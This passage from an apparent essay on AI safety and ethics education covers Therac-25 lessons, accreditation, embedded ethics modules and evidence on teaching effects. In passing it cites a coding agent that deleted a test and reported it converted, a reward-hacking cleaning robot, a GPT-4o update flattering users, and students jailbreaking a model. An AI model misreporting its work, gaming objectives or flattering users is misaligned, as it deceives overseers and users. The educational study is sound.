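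This lesson applies to AI agents. A developer who can't find every loophole in an agent's objective can still stop it from deleting files without approval, just as a mechanical interlock could have stopped the Therac-25's beam. Students can also learn not to rely on a system's own reports of its performance. The Therac-25 reported an underdose because the radiation had overwhelmed its sensors, and the coding agent that deleted a test reported that it had converted the test.

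The Therac-25 is a misleading example in another respect. Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements, not from mistakes in the code. Software that follows a flawed specification exactly can still cause an accident, and such an accident is much closer to a specification failure in machine learning than a race condition is. The cleaning robot that dumps its dirt has no coding error, so a student who had learned only to check that the program worked as written would find nothing wrong with it.

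In USAFA's *Case Study*, a lesson from a computer science course at the US Air Force Academy, students spend two and a half to three hours reading Leveson's account of the Therac-25 accidents, then an hour discussing it in class. Huff and Brown (2021) argue in *Teaching Therac* that even simple cases can help students learn to make appropriate distinctions. Teachers were free to use the case but not required to. Thirty years after the accidents, Leveson still thought that computer science practitioners needed a better education in engineering for safety.

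### The attempt to license software engineers

In 1993, Leveson and Turner predicted that more accidents like these would make certification of software engineers "inevitable". That same year, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society began a joint effort to make software engineering a profession. Texas recognised software engineering as a licensed discipline and issued its first licence in 1998. The joint committee supported Texas, but the ACM disagreed and withdrew in May 1999.

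The ACM argued that knowledge of how to build reliable software was too immature to support a licence. It thought that even if that knowledge matured, a licence would falsely assure the public that its holder was competent. Opponents also complained that candidates would have to pass engineering exams covering physics and chemistry, which most programmers never use.

Supporters could answer that a licence makes a particular person responsible. In a lawsuit over the Therac-25, none of the AECL employees questioned could describe the education or experience of the programmer who wrote its software. If the law had required a licensed engineer to approve the machine, AECL would have had to know who was qualified to approve it, and that engineer could have lost the licence, as Gillum and Duncan did. But an exam for programmers wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the software became so dangerous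 only after the company left out the interlocks.

Licensing attracted few people. By May 2002, Texas had issued 44 licences to software engineers. A national exam followed in April 2013, but its first five sittings drew only 81 candidates in total, and the organisers ended it in April 2019. Most employers had never asked for the licence, so programmers had little reason to study for it, and universities had little reason to prepare them. Several Canadian provinces do license software engineers, so such a system is possible.

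The joint effort did produce a code of ethics for software engineers, which the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society both approved as a standard for teaching as well as practice. However, the code was not backed by a licence. The ACM's objections to licensing would be at least as strong for machine learning, where specialists know less about how to show that a system is safe.

### How security became a required topic

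Accreditation of computer science degrees began in 1985. Like the curriculum guidelines, it has long covered social and ethical issues, but security is the best example of how quickly it can add a subject. According to Schilling (2025), in *The State of the Practice Integrating Security in ABET Accredited Computer Science*, the 2008 guidelines reported urgent requests from industry to make security compulsory for all computing graduates. The 2013 guidelines made security a separate subject area. A proposal to add it to the accreditation rules was accepted in 2017, and since 2019 every accredited computing degree has had to cover it. The formal change took two years, but it came eleven years after the guidelines reported the requests.

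Schilling then examined the course catalogues of 81 accredited computer science programmes, chosen at random from 359. In this sample, 43% required a course focused on security, and 19% covered security within other required courses. In the remaining 38%, or about 31 programmes, the catalogue didn't show where students learned about security.

Those programmes may still have taught it. Catalogues go out of date, lecturers cover things that aren't in them, and accreditation inspectors see more detailed documents. For these reasons, Schilling hopes the results are too pessimistic. The sample of 81 also leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points. But the rule requires only "principles and practices of security and privacy in computing", with no minimum number of hours. A department could meet this by requiring a whole course or by adding a few lectures to an existing one, and an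 outsider would have trouble telling how much its students had learned.

The rule reached many students. The 81 programmes in the sample reported about 6,000 graduates a year. If they are representative, all 359 programmes produce about 27,000 a year. But accreditation is less common in computer science than in engineering, so it misses many departments, possibly including some that train the most machine learning developers.

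### What accreditation requires now

ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) sets the rules for reviews in 2026–27. Graduates of any accredited computing degree must be able to "make informed judgments in computing practice based on legal and ethical principles". The degree must also cover "local and global impacts of computing solutions on individuals, organizations, and society". Data science degrees must cover data ethics, including algorithmic fairness. A class on the biased hiring model could count towards any of these requirements, but so could a class on copyright.

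ABET requires departments to assess whether graduates can make such judgments, which is stronger than a requirement to mention ethics. But departments may assess only a sample of students, so a programme could meet the standard without every student having to pass an ethics question. The requirement therefore doesn't by itself reach "required of all" on the five-level scale.

ABET may soon have separate rules for degrees in AI. CSAB, which leads the writing of ABET's computing criteria, took responsibility for AI and machine learning degrees in October 2024. The first draft, a year later, listed seven fundamental topics, including "Ethics and responsible AI". *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (CSAB, 2026) changed this topic to "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI". The new text also requires graduates to be able to evaluate AI systems, whereas the draft mentioned only designing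 and implementing them.

ABET's computing commission approved the new criteria in July 2026. CSAB expected the final vote on 6 November, after which the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027. They would apply only to degrees with AI, machine learning or a similar term in the title, and only if a university sought accreditation. Muzny and colleagues found just 73 American AI majors by April 2026, so the criteria would not affect most people who study machine learning as part of another degree.

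The criteria for AI degrees make optimisation compulsory but don't mention alignment, reward hacking or human oversight. A department could satisfy the ethics topic with classes on bias and data protection. It could teach alignment more technically under the requirement to evaluate AI systems, by having students ask whether a metric measures what people want. But students might only calculate accuracy on a held-out test set.

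Two other proposals would affect all accredited computing degrees. One would add the "responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the tools and skills students must learn. This could include checking a coding agent's work, which is part of oversight, but a department might teach only the rules on using chatbots for homework. The other would define professional responsibilities as obligations "expressed through established codes of professional ethics and conduct". Departments would then have a reason to teach codes such as the ACM's, with its warning about machine learning. CSAB expects final action on both in autumn 2027.

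### Embedded EthiCS

Departments can add ethics to their courses without waiting for accreditors to require it. In 2017, the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons started Embedded EthiCS at Harvard, which adds short ethics modules to ordinary computer science courses. Philosophers design the modules with the lecturers, and usually teach one class in the course and set an assignment. Students can therefore discuss discrimination while learning to build a classifier, instead of two years later in an ethics course.

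Adding single-class ethics modules to existing courses answers two common objections from instructors. Lecturers don't have to become experts in ethics, and one class takes much less time than a new compulsory course. Eight courses with one 75-minute module each would give a student ten hours of teaching. But people have to prepare and teach the modules every year, and students can miss them unless the department puts them in courses that everyone takes.

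Other universities, including Stanford and Toronto, developed similar programmes. Mozilla's Responsible Computer Science Challenge, launched in 2018, gave universities grants to add ethics to their courses. These programmes show that a department can add a subject to existing courses without waiting for a licensing board or a new edition of the guidelines, though not whether such modules change what students do.

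An alignment module could work the same way, using one class of a compulsory machine learning course to cover the cleaning robot's loophole. Lecturers could probably teach much of this themselves, though a philosopher would help with the question of whose intentions the robot should follow.

### The routes open to machine learning

| Route | Result in computing | Position for machine learning |
|---|---|---|
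| Professional code | A duty to avoid harm, binding only on members | The ACM code has mentioned machine learning since 2018 |
| Curriculum guidelines | Recommended hours for social and ethical issues | CS2023 covers some neighbouring topics but doesn't name alignment |
| Teaching cases | Therac-25, where teachers choose to use it | Teachers can already use reward hacking and misbehaving agents |
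| Licensing | Few licences, and an exam that closed | No comparable licence for those who train models |
| Accreditation | Ethics and security in every accredited degree | AI criteria due in autumn 2027 if approved, without alignment by name |
| Embedded modules | Ethics inside technical courses | Available to any department that can staff them |

Only accreditation made a topic compulsory across many universities, and even then departments decided how much of it to teach. A module in a required course can make a topic compulsory within one university. Codes and guidelines helped by giving accreditors and teachers something to refer to. Security, for example, was in the guidelines before accreditors required it.

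Security became an accreditation requirement six years after the 2013 guidelines made it a subject area. If alignment first appeared in the successor to CS2023, perhaps around 2033, the same delay would make it a requirement in 2039. But accreditors can act sooner, without waiting for new guidelines. CSAB added "secure" to the AI criteria within nine months of the first draft, and it could also add faulty objectives and human oversight in a later revision.

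## What ethics and safety teaching changes

An accreditor can require departments to teach a subject, but it can't guarantee that graduates will use it. For example, a graduate who had studied proxies might be able to define one in an exam, recognise one in an unfamiliar project such as the hiring model that copied past managers' choices, care enough to mention it, and delay the release until someone dealt with it. A course could easily teach the definition without affecting whether graduates would delay a release.

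Researchers have studied what students think and feel after a course far more often than what they later do. *Teaching Ethics in Computing* (Brown, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 100 papers on ethics teaching in university computing courses. 69% of them evaluated the teaching, mostly through students' self-reports, course evaluations and instructors' reflections. Many of the papers described students' knowledge as particularly hard to measure.

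This partly reflects what teachers are trying to achieve. In *Towards a More Inclusive Curriculum*, Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) asked American computing educators who had taught ethics to rank six learning outcomes. The educators ranked awareness of computing's good and bad effects on society first. A survey of attitudes is a reasonable way to check awareness, but it can't show whether a student could find a fault in a reward function.

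Most of this research is about ethics rather than alignment, so applying it to alignment involves some guesswork.

### Effect sizes

Researchers often report the result of a course as an effect size, which allows them to compare studies that used different tests. The usual formula is

d = (average with the course − average without it) / standard deviation

Suppose two classes take the same test on faulty objectives. The class that studied reward hacking averages 64 out of 100 and the other averages 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. The effect size is 4/10, or 0.4. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores are normally distributed, the average student in the first class did better than about 66% of the second class.

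Many studies have no comparison class and only test the same students before and after the course. Any change in scores then includes the effects of whatever else happened in between, such as a scandal in the news or practice in answering the questions. How much a large effect means also depends on the test. Students who had rehearsed definitions in class could improve by a standard deviation on a test of definitions and still miss the loophole in the cleaning robot's reward.

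### Knowledge

The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (Antes, Murphy and colleagues, 2009) combined 26 evaluations of ethics programmes for scientists and found that they were "modest" in overall effectiveness. The results depended on what a programme taught and how, but also on the evaluator's field and choice of measure, so some courses may have looked better than others because they had an easier test. In 2017, Watts and colleagues combined 66 studies and found sizable benefits. They thought that courses had improved considerably over the previous decade.

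Both conclusions combine different outcomes, which can be misleading. If a course has an effect of 0.8 on knowledge and none on conduct, the average is 0.4, which sounds like a moderate success at both. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, which analysed 75 effect sizes from 30 studies, concluded that researchers should investigate the different learning outcomes separately.

Ethics teaching seems to have had less effect in business courses. *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* (2009) found a minimal impact on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. Machine learning graduates who go into industry will work under commercial pressure, so this result may be as relevant to them as the results from science. But none of these meta-analyses covered teaching about why a system exploits its objective.

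Finding loopholes in a reward function may be easier to teach and test than ethics, because an examiner can check whether a student has found a real loophole in, for example, a cleaning robot's reward. A competent lecture would very likely improve marks on such a question. It is much less certain that students would still think to look for loopholes a year later, with a different system and no examiner.

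### Judgement

Judgement is harder to test because people have to recognise a problem without being told which lesson applies. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the ACM's code of ethics and compared their answers with those of the rest. The code had no observed effect on the answers.

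The study could have missed a small effect. If the 168 participants were split evenly, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.43 standard deviations on any one scenario. But participants had the code of ethics fresh in their minds when they answered, so it was more likely to influence them than to influence a developer who last read it at university and now has a deadline.

Reading a code is also very different from taking a course. Most developers presumably already agree that they should avoid harm, and reminding them doesn't help them see where the harm will come from. But in McNamara and colleagues' study, participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in it themselves, according to It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises software research. The sample was very small, and people who follow such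 stories may have cared more to begin with. If the result holds up, it would support teaching with cases such as the Therac-25 or the GPT-4o update that flattered its users.

*Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (2022), by Cech, Finelli and two colleagues, describes a study of 120 working American engineers recruited through an online platform for paid tasks. The engineers imagined working on a phone camera and discovering that their supervisor had falsified data, for example about toxic materials or the camera's inability to recognise some skin tones. Those who remembered being taught about public welfare as undergraduates were less likely to call the problem irrelevant to their work and less uncomfortable about reporting it.

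The researchers randomly assigned each engineer a version of the dilemma, but they couldn't choose who had received the training. Engineers with a strong interest in public welfare may have picked courses that covered it, or remembered those courses better.

One of the results is also hard to interpret. The trained engineers were less likely to think that such dilemmas are common, which the researchers took as a good sign because people can play down a problem by calling it normal. But their paper also cites an interview study in which 72.5% of engineers had witnessed or been involved in an ethical dilemma at work, so an engineer who thinks dilemmas are common may be well informed. A good alignment course would probably make students expect faulty objectives more often.

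### Attitudes

Engineering students' concern for the public may even fall during their degrees. For *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), Erin Cech, a sociologist now at the University of Michigan, followed 326 engineering students from four American colleges. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*, the study tracked beliefs about professional and ethical responsibilities, the consequences of technology, how people use machines, and social consciousness. Cech later wrote in *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* that these concerns did not recover after the students started work.

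The colleges had very different histories and missions, but their students' beliefs differed little. According to a summary of *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, students thought their programmes treated ethical and social issues as less central than mathematics, science and other technical subjects. Cech blames this culture for the decline. The study followed only engineering students, so it's hard to know how much of the decline would have happened in any degree, or simply with age. In a 2022 survey of 128 computing and engineering students, cited by Barkhuff and colleagues, attitudes to social responsibility were "stagnant" rather than falling.

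If Cech is right about the cause, the rest of a student's training could undercut an occasional lecture on alignment. A student may hear once that a high score can be misleading, then spend the rest of the term on assignments that reward high scores. Deducting marks when students exploit a loophole in an assignment might do more than another lecture.

Embedded ethics modules are meant to counter this sort of disengagement. In one of the more careful evaluations, *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec, Magnani and colleagues at Northeastern University studied five courses in autumn 2021, including ones on AI, machine learning and web development. Each module took no more than two classes. In the AI course, students discussed how self-driving cars should make trade-offs and looked for sources of bias in automated decisions. In the machine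 learning course, they tried to design a fair hiring procedure.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and surveyed students before and after the modules. Students rated their agreement with four target statements on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also asked a question about the past, whose answer the modules should not have affected.

| Statement, shortened | Before | After | Change |
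|---|---|---|---|
| All technology design involves values at several points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
| Any design choice the law permits is morally acceptable | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
| Check: before enrolling, I was confident I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

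All four target answers moved in the direction the researchers wanted, but answers to the check question moved as much as those to the second statement. After allowing for this, only the changes in the first and third statements were statistically significant. If answers to the first statement had a standard deviation of 0.9, its effect size would be about 0.38. Some of the other statements had little room for improvement; for example, 64% of students had already given the strongest possible answer to the second statement before the module.

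The study had no comparison group. Its final analysis covered 189 of the 416 students enrolled, because the researchers excluded anyone who rushed the survey, missed the module or failed to complete both surveys properly. The survey statements were also close to what the modules taught, so a student might agree that design involves values because the class had been convincing, or because that was obviously the lecturer's view.

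Students also reported that the module had made them better at noticing ethical implications (an average of 4.13) and more motivated to address them in their careers (4.03). To check whether students were just being polite, Kopec and colleagues asked whether the module had improved their programming, and most didn't think so (2.58). This only partly rules out politeness, because even students who were being polite would know that the module hadn't taught programming.

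The University of Toronto runs similar modules. Its *Modules* lists four aims: to connect ethics with the course content, let students feel safe giving opinions, make the experience enjoyable, and make students enthusiastic about learning more. These are sensible aims for a teacher, but a module could achieve all of them without affecting anyone's decisions as an engineer. Horton, Liu and colleagues (2024) take up the harder question in *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?*

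Ethics teaching is getting more attention at computing education conferences. At SIGCSE in February 2026, William Rebelsky of Grinnell College presented a paper on the impacts of adding ethics modules to individual courses. *Starting with DEI and Ethics* (2026), from the same conference, describes a first-year computer science course that also covered ethics and diversity, equity and inclusion. Students came to see these subjects as more important and understood substantially better how they relate to technical practice. The improved understanding is closer to what an alignment lesson needs to achieve. Both results come from surveys of students in one course.

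### Conduct

Cech and Finelli later ran a larger survey, reported in *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), that asked a representative sample of practising American engineers about real events at work. Those who had learned about their responsibilities to the public in engineering classes were more likely to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and to have acted on something that concerned them. Nearly a third of engineers reported no such training anywhere.

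In an article on the news site Stuff, the researchers wrote that their sample was over 500 and that trained engineers were 30% more likely to have noticed an issue and 52% more likely to have taken action. These are relative figures, so the practical difference depends on how many untrained engineers did the same. For example, if 20% of untrained engineers had taken action, about 30% of trained engineers would have, compared with about 3% if only 2% of untrained engineers had.

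This is probably the best evidence that teaching affects what engineers do, but it depends on people's memories. Memory alone could produce a difference of about this size. Suppose 200 engineers all took the same class and it had no effect on any of them. Half are conscientious people, of whom 80% remember the class and 60% have noticed an ethical issue at work. Of the other half, 40% remember the class and 30% have noticed an issue. If remembering and noticing are otherwise unrelated, the results would be:

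| | Engineers | Noticed an issue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the class | 120 | 48 + 12 = 60 | 50% |
| Don't remember it | 80 | 12 + 18 = 30 | 37.5% |

The engineers who remember the class are a third more likely to have noticed an issue, although the class did nothing.

Another of Cech and Finelli's results counts against this explanation. Training at work, in professional societies or elsewhere in college had comparatively little association with what engineers noticed or did. If conscientious people remembered all their training better, these kinds of training should have looked effective too. Perhaps ethics is more convincing when an engineering lecturer teaches it as part of engineering, as Russell would expect, or perhaps the departments that taught it were better in other ways. The finding is discouraging for companies that rely on compliance courses.

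An experiment avoids these problems by choosing at random who gets the teaching. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues did this with classes on the ethics of eating animals, and looked at what students ate instead of asking what they believed. According to *Teaching epistemic integrity to promote reliable scientific communication*, both the original experiment and a direct replication found that the classes reduced meat-eating at a local restaurant.

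These experiments are rare and valuable evidence that an ethics class can change behaviour outside the classroom. But they don't show that the change would survive the pressures of an engineering job. A student can order a vegetarian meal at the next lunch without anyone's permission, while an engineer who decides that a metric is faulty may have to persuade a manager, delay a launch and annoy colleagues, perhaps years after the class.

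Research misconduct is a closer equivalent for scientists, since it can also bring professional rewards. The evidence there is less encouraging, with *Reliability and validation of an attitude scale regarding responsible conduct in research* reporting mixed results from studies of whether ethics education reduces misconduct. One study it cites found that researchers who considered their knowledge of research ethics inadequate were more likely to have committed some form of misconduct. More teaching might have improved their behavior, or they might have been claiming ignorance to excuse what they had already done.

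### Courses on AI ethics and safety

Studies of AI courses tend to sound more positive. *Ethics in AI Engineering Education* (Perez-Medina and Cisternas-Garcia, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of AI ethics teaching in higher education, published between 2021 and May 2025. Twenty reported substantial improvements in ethical understanding, and the other five found gaps in depth, tools or institutional support.

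A count like this gives a small study as much weight as a large one, and it can't include courses that nobody wrote up. Suppose every lecturer whose course went well published the result, but only one in five of the others did. If 20 successes and 5 disappointments were published, there would be 25 disappointments in total, and the success rate would be 44% rather than the 80% found among published courses. Nobody knows how selective publication is here, but lecturers have more reason to write about a new course if it worked.

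*The AI Policy Module* (2025) found small changes in students' views after a graduate computing ethics course added three lectures on AI ethics and regulation. The survey received 44 responses before the lectures and 30 afterwards. Students rated 14 statements from 1 to 5, and the average rating changed by a statistically significant amount for six of them. Worry about the ethical impact of current AI rose from 3.66 to 4.10, and support for doing more to protect society from its harms rose from 3.95 to 4.33. Students also became slightly more inclined to think the government already regulates AI adequately (2.41 to 2.67), though on average they still disagreed.

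The largest change, from 3.11 to 3.67, was on the question about following news on AI regulation. The question's wording seems to have changed from whether students tended to follow the news to whether they would, and people often intend to read more news than they do.

With 14 questions and the usual 5% threshold, fewer than one change should look significant by chance, so six is more than luck would explain. But the test treated the average before the lectures as exact, although it came from only 44 responses. For groups of 44 and 30 with the same spread of answers, the margin of error is about 30% wider than the test assumed. The students who skipped the second survey may also have been the least interested. Only the two statements about protecting users and society from harm had results strong enough to remain significant after a strict correction for the number of questions.

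Students ended the module more worried and more willing to discuss regulation, but the answers that didn't change significantly matter more for alignment. These included students' confidence that they could apply ethical principles and implement policies in their own work on AI.

For their assignment, groups of students could either get an AI model to break its own rules or adjust a model so that it followed an ethical principle. All 18 groups chose to break the rules, and the researchers suspect this was because aligning a model is much harder. They also asked each group to propose a way of preventing the harm. Many groups wrote little more than that the model shouldn't give such answers, although some suggested technical measures, such as filtering its output or training it further against attacks. These proposals are better evidence of what the students could do than their ratings of how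 worried they were.

The Japanese graduate course that Phan and colleagues developed covers alignment more directly, including outer and inner alignment. The university surveyed all 35 students at the end, and 19 replied. Eleven said they had "sufficiently" achieved the course's aim for reasoning about ethics and safety and five said "somewhat", together 84% of respondents. One was neutral and two answered "not at all".

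The 84% figure covers only the 19 students who replied. The share for the whole class could be anywhere from 46%, if none of the other 16 students felt they had achieved this, to 91%, if all of them did. There was no test at the start, so students who already understood the subject could have given the same answer as those who learned it on the course. The share was also 84% for the basics of machine learning and for overall satisfaction, which suggests that some students may have been rating the course as a whole.

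Phan and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and they plan to test students before and after the course and have reviewers mark their work against set criteria. One group has already turned its project into a paper for a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. This is some evidence that doesn't depend on students' self-assessments, but it comes from only one group and doesn't show what a typical student learned.

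Field's reading experiment did use random assignment, but it was small and measured only opinions.

### Careers

Independent safety programmes such as BlueDot Impact, ARENA and MATS aim to influence people's careers. Careers are easier to observe than judgements, because a programme can check where its graduates work. It is much harder to work out where they would have worked otherwise.

The share of a course's graduates who work in AI safety can overstate the course's effect. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA's course in June 2026, eight already worked in AI safety or had a fellowship in it. If 20 of the 26, including those eight, worked in the field a year later, the share would be 77%, but only 12 of them would be new. If nine of those 12 would have found a job in safety anyway, the course would have added three people to the field.

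The real number could be higher or lower, but a large adjustment seems likely because these programmes mostly attract and choose people who are already interested in AI safety. An organisation that is good at picking future safety researchers will have graduates with successful safety careers even if it teaches them nothing.

Counting jobs can also make a programme look less useful than it is. Someone who was going to join the field anyway may do better research after five weeks of practice, or start a year earlier. Some of the rise in ARENA participants' confidence about evaluations probably reflects real skill, although confidence can grow faster than competence. A practical test taken before and after the course, marked by someone who didn't know which answers came from when, would show how much their skill had improved.

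MATS has the data for a better comparison, because its mentors rank several hundred applicants and most of them don't get an offer. Applicants just below the cut-off should be very similar to those just above it, so a large difference in their later careers would probably be due to the programme. This would work only if the ranking largely decided who got in, and a single year might have too few applicants near the cut-off. Many of those who just missed an offer would also join another programme, so the comparison would measure the benefit of MATS over their next best option rather than over no programme at all.

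None of this would show how the same teaching would affect an engineer who never thought of applying. The reasons these programmes give for selecting people carefully are also reasons not to expect the same results from a compulsory course.

### How to measure engineering decisions

| Outcome | Main evidence | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Meta-analyses of ethics teaching in science | Fairly good for ethics; little on faulty objectives |
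| Judgement | McNamara and colleagues' experiment; made-up dilemmas | Weak for courses; reading a code seems to do little |
| Attitudes | Surveys before and after modules; Cech's study of students | Plentiful, but the changes are small and few studies have comparison groups |
| Conduct | Schwitzgebel's experiments; Cech and Finelli's national survey | Good for one personal choice; suggestive for engineers |
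| Careers | What graduates of safety programmes go on to do | Weak, because the programmes select people who are likely to enter the field |

Cech and Finelli's survey comes closest to measuring later engineering decisions, but it relied on engineers' own accounts. Neither Cech and Finelli nor the evaluators of the Northeastern, AI policy and Japanese courses checked whether people built anything differently after the teaching.

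A university could test this with a modest experiment. It could randomly give half of a machine learning class a lesson on reward hacking and the other half a lesson on something else. Some weeks later, in an assignment that didn't mention reward hacking, students would train a model on a score with a hidden loophole. The researchers would count how many students in each group noticed that the high score was misleading and reported it. Each group would then get the other lesson, so that nobody missed out.

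If 20% of students would report the problem without the lesson and 40% with it, a study would need about 80 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Northeastern's modules reached more than twice that many students in one term. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 students in each group, so several universities might have to take part. Students would also talk to each other, which would make the difference look smaller.

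Students in a class don't face a launch date or a manager who wants good news, so companies would have to run the most important version of this experiment. Microsoft, for example, could have invited teams to its threat-modelling workshops in random order and compared how often trained and untrained teams found a serious fault before release. It would need to judge carefully how serious each fault was, because a team could raise its count by reporting trivial ones.
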